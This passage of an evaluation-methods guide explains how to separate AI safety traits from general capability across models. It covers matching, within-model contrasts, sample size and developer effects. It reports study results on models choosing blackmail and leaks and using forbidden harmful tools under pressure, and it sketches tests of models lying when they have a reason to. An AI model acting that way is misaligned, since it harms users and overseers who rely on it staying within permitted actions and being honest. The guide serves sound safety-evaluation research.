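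MMLU and GPQA partly test knowledge, but agents also need to plan and use tools. A partial correlation in this audit may therefore reflect agent skills that the capability score doesn't measure.

### Comparing models of similar capability

In matching, the evaluator picks models with nearly equal capability scores and compares them on the trait. This is easier to explain than partial correlation and doesn't assume a linear relationship. Wang and colleagues later added 19 models to some of their tests. In these expanded tests, o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. Each model made 100 decisions, so chance can't explain gaps that large. Because the capability scores were close, the kind of knowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure can't explain them either.

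Matching requires enough models at the same level, which is hard at the frontier, where one or two models may be ahead of all the others. It also assumes that models with equal scores are equally capable. Suppose a model from a strong family and one from a weak family both score 150. By chance, the first probably scored below its true capability and the second above, so the first is probably more capable. As with partial correlation, the remedy is to build the capability score from more benchmarks.

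### Changing one condition within each model

An evaluator can do without capability scores by testing each model in two conditions and comparing how much each model's score changes between them. If capability raises or lowers a model's score equally in both conditions, it doesn't affect that change.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, gave models tasks that they could apparently complete with either a safe tool or a forbidden, harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model was told that the error was not its fault. Messages then put the model under growing pressure, such as a tighter deadline. In another condition, the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although the prompt still described its dangers. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model used the harmful tool at any point:

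| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |

A test without pressure would not have shown how differently Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash respond to it. The two models were almost equally safe without pressure, but pressure added 9 points to Claude's score and 74 to Gemini's.

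Some of the increase may come from the extra turns rather than the pressure. A model had up to 12 turns without pressure and up to 156 in the full run, so it had many more chances to use the harmful tool. Running it for 156 turns without pressure would separate the two effects. Changing the tool's name is a cleaner comparison because the number of turns stays the same. For o4-mini, the name alone made a difference of more than 43 points.

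Changes in score are also hard to compare when models start from very different levels. Pressure raised Qwen 3 8B's score by 17 points, far less than it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but Qwen's score could have risen by at most 42 points. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that Qwen is more resistant to pressure.

The two tools were meant to be equivalent so that a model's ability wouldn't affect its choice. But the harmful tool needed no input, while the safe one needed information the model had to look up first. A weak model might have chosen the harmful tool partly because it was easier to use.

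Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, show that a difference between two conditions can itself depend on capability. They gave 15 models 400 requests for advice from fictional people whose options were limited in ways they didn't mention, such as by a travel ban. A grading model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer understood the person's situation and whether the person could act on the advice. (They call the second rating "Capability", but it concerns what the user can do, not how strong the model is.)

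Every model was rated lower for usable advice than for understanding, with an average drop of 24%. The drop was 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model overall, and 28% to 37% for the four weakest. Stronger models had smaller drops, so subtracting one rating from the other didn't remove the effect of general capability. The average size of the drop is also somewhat arbitrary, because a rating of 4 may be easier to get for understanding than for usable advice.

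### Preparing every model equally

One model may beat another on a test because it has practised similar tasks. To control for this, an evaluator can fine-tune every model on the task before comparing them, a method called train-before-test. The cross-prediction experiment in *Looking Inward* used a similar control, giving two models the same kind and amount of training on one model's behaviour.

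*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better after this kind of preparation. Rankings that already agreed, such as those on GSM8K and a variant of it, did not change. The preparation used reinforcement learning without training data, whereas earlier work needed training examples for each task.

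We would expect better agreement if unequal practice had distorted the original rankings. It doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, because training could also erase real differences between models. The method assumes that every model benefits fully from the same preparation. The evaluator must also be able to train every model, which usually limits the method to open-weight models.

Fine-tuning a model on a test of a trait such as honesty may only teach it to show that trait on that test. An evaluator could instead use neutral questions to train the models on the answer format, then check that their behaviour on a separate test of the trait hasn't changed.

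### When there are too few models

Estimating a correlation across models reliably takes many models, even if each one answers many questions. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how many of R-Judge's safe records a model recognised and how well it did on AgentHarm. Across their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

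The correlation between recognising safe records and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

An evaluator can work out in advance what a sample could detect. With n models, the smallest true correlation that has an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level is about:

tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and 2.80 is 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.

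| Number of models | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.73 |
| 19 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

Adjusting for one capability score reduces statistical precision about as much as removing one model from the sample. The audit based most of its adjusted correlations on 19 to 21 models, so the small ones for task success don't rule out a moderate relationship. Wang and colleagues make the same point.

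Sehwag and colleagues were less careful with a similar result. They found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety under pressure and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and concluded that capability and safety are "largely decoupled". But they had only 12 models, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.50 to 0.64, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between an earlier version of the ratings and their own capability score.

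A narrow range of capability causes a related problem. Iranmanesh and colleagues report that stronger models' advice isn't consistently safer. The rank correlation between overall quality and safety is about 0.14 among the eight best models in their table, but 0.87 over all 15. So the very weak models gave much less safe advice, while differences in safety among the strong ones had little to do with overall quality. Reporting only one of these correlations would mislead readers. The overall score leaves out the safety ratings, but the same grading model gave both, which may have raised the correlation.

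### Shared developers and release dates

Models from one developer share data, training methods and safety policies, so they aren't independent observations. In *PropensityBench*, Google's three models used the harmful tool under pressure in 68% to 79% of scenarios, and OpenAI's four did so in 11% to 46%. The study's twelve models come from five developers, so we learn less from them than we would from twelve unrelated models.

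A correlation across all models can also hide opposite patterns within developers. In Wang and colleagues' larger sample, OpenAI's stronger models were better at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of 0.59 over eight models), while Mistral's stronger models were worse (−1.00 over four). The Mistral figure is weak evidence by itself, because four models can line up perfectly by chance. Still, when developers differ this much, a single line fitted to all models describes the effect of capability poorly, and the residuals partly reflect who built each model.

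An evaluator can check the result by repeating the analysis with one developer left out at a time, or by resampling whole developers when calculating the confidence interval. Leaving out one developer changed the +0.02 correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm to values between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

Release date can also be a hidden cause of correlations between tests, because newer models are usually stronger and may have had more safety training. Suppose two safety tests and the capability score each have a correlation of 0.8 with release date and nothing else in common. The two tests then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adjusting for capability reduces this only to 0.39, which could be mistaken for a shared trait, while adjusting for release date reduces it to zero.

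The relationship between capability and a trait may also change between generations of models. Across Wang and colleagues' original 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. For the 19 models they added in July 2026 the correlation was +0.07, and for all 40 it was −0.16. The change could still be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to apply an adjustment estimated on old models to new ones. Comparing models released within the same few months helps, if there are enough of them. Adjusting for both release date and capability is less useful when the two rise together, because little variation is left to analyse.

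### When capability is part of the trait

Some traits consist partly of ability. A model can't avoid a planted instruction it fails to detect, or flag a gap in its knowledge that it can't identify. If a stronger model is safer because it recognizes danger better, adjusting its safety score for capability removes a real improvement.

A company choosing a model to monitor its other agents has no reason to adjust scores for general capability. On R-Judge, average accuracy over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the company needs a model that catches dangerous actions, whatever makes it good at catching them. Adjusted scores would favour a weak model that misses many dangerous actions, but fewer than its MMLU score predicts.

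A safety researcher might want the adjusted result. Ren and colleagues argue that if a trait improves with capability, it will probably improve in future models anyway, so researchers may do more good by working on problems that stronger models still have. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, although even a high correlation among past models may not hold for future ones.

The evaluator should therefore decide before the analysis which abilities belong to the trait. For honesty, the evaluator could treat a model's ability to recognise its uncertainty as part of the trait and its factual knowledge as something to control for. It is often better to do this through the design of the test than by adjusting the scores. For example, the evaluator could first find, for each model, questions it answers correctly in a neutral setting, then check whether it gives false answers to them when it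 has a reason to lie. This removes most of the effect of differences in knowledge, although the models will get somewhat different questions.

### A recommended order of analysis

1. Decide whether the claim is about how models behave or about why. For behaviour alone, compare the actual scores and stop there.
2. Check the metric by calculating what a model would score if it always gave the same answer. Count invalid output and failed attempts separately from refusals.
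3. Build the capability score from at least five benchmarks, leaving out the trait test, and plot the trait against it. Mark each model's developer and release date.
4. Report the correlation with its interval and the number of models and developers. Work out the smallest correlation the sample could have detected.
5. Compare models of similar capability, preferably released around the same time.
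6. Calculate residuals or partial correlations, using several plausible reliabilities. Repeat the analysis without each developer in turn.
7. If a difference remains, test it with a contrast within each model, or with a second test of the same trait in another format.

With few models, steps 5 and 7 are usually more informative than step 6, because they don't depend on fitting a line through a handful of points.

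| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Model A has the better actual score | "A gave fewer false answers than B on this test", with no claim about the reason |
| The trait score has a high correlation with capability | "In these models, the score mostly rises with capability", which doesn't mean that the trait is unreal |
| The trait score has a low correlation with capability | "We found little relationship with capability in these models", followed by the interval |
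| Nothing clear remains after adjustment | "We found no difference beyond what capability predicts, but could have missed one smaller than" the detectable size |
| Two tests still agree after adjustment | "The tests share something that our capability score doesn't capture" |
| Models with similar capability scores differ clearly | "A was safer than B on this test, although their capability scores were similar" |
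| A change of condition affects one model more | "Pressure increased harmful choices more in A than in B", with both starting levels |
| A difference remains after equal training | "With the same preparation, A did better than B", which applies to the retrained models |
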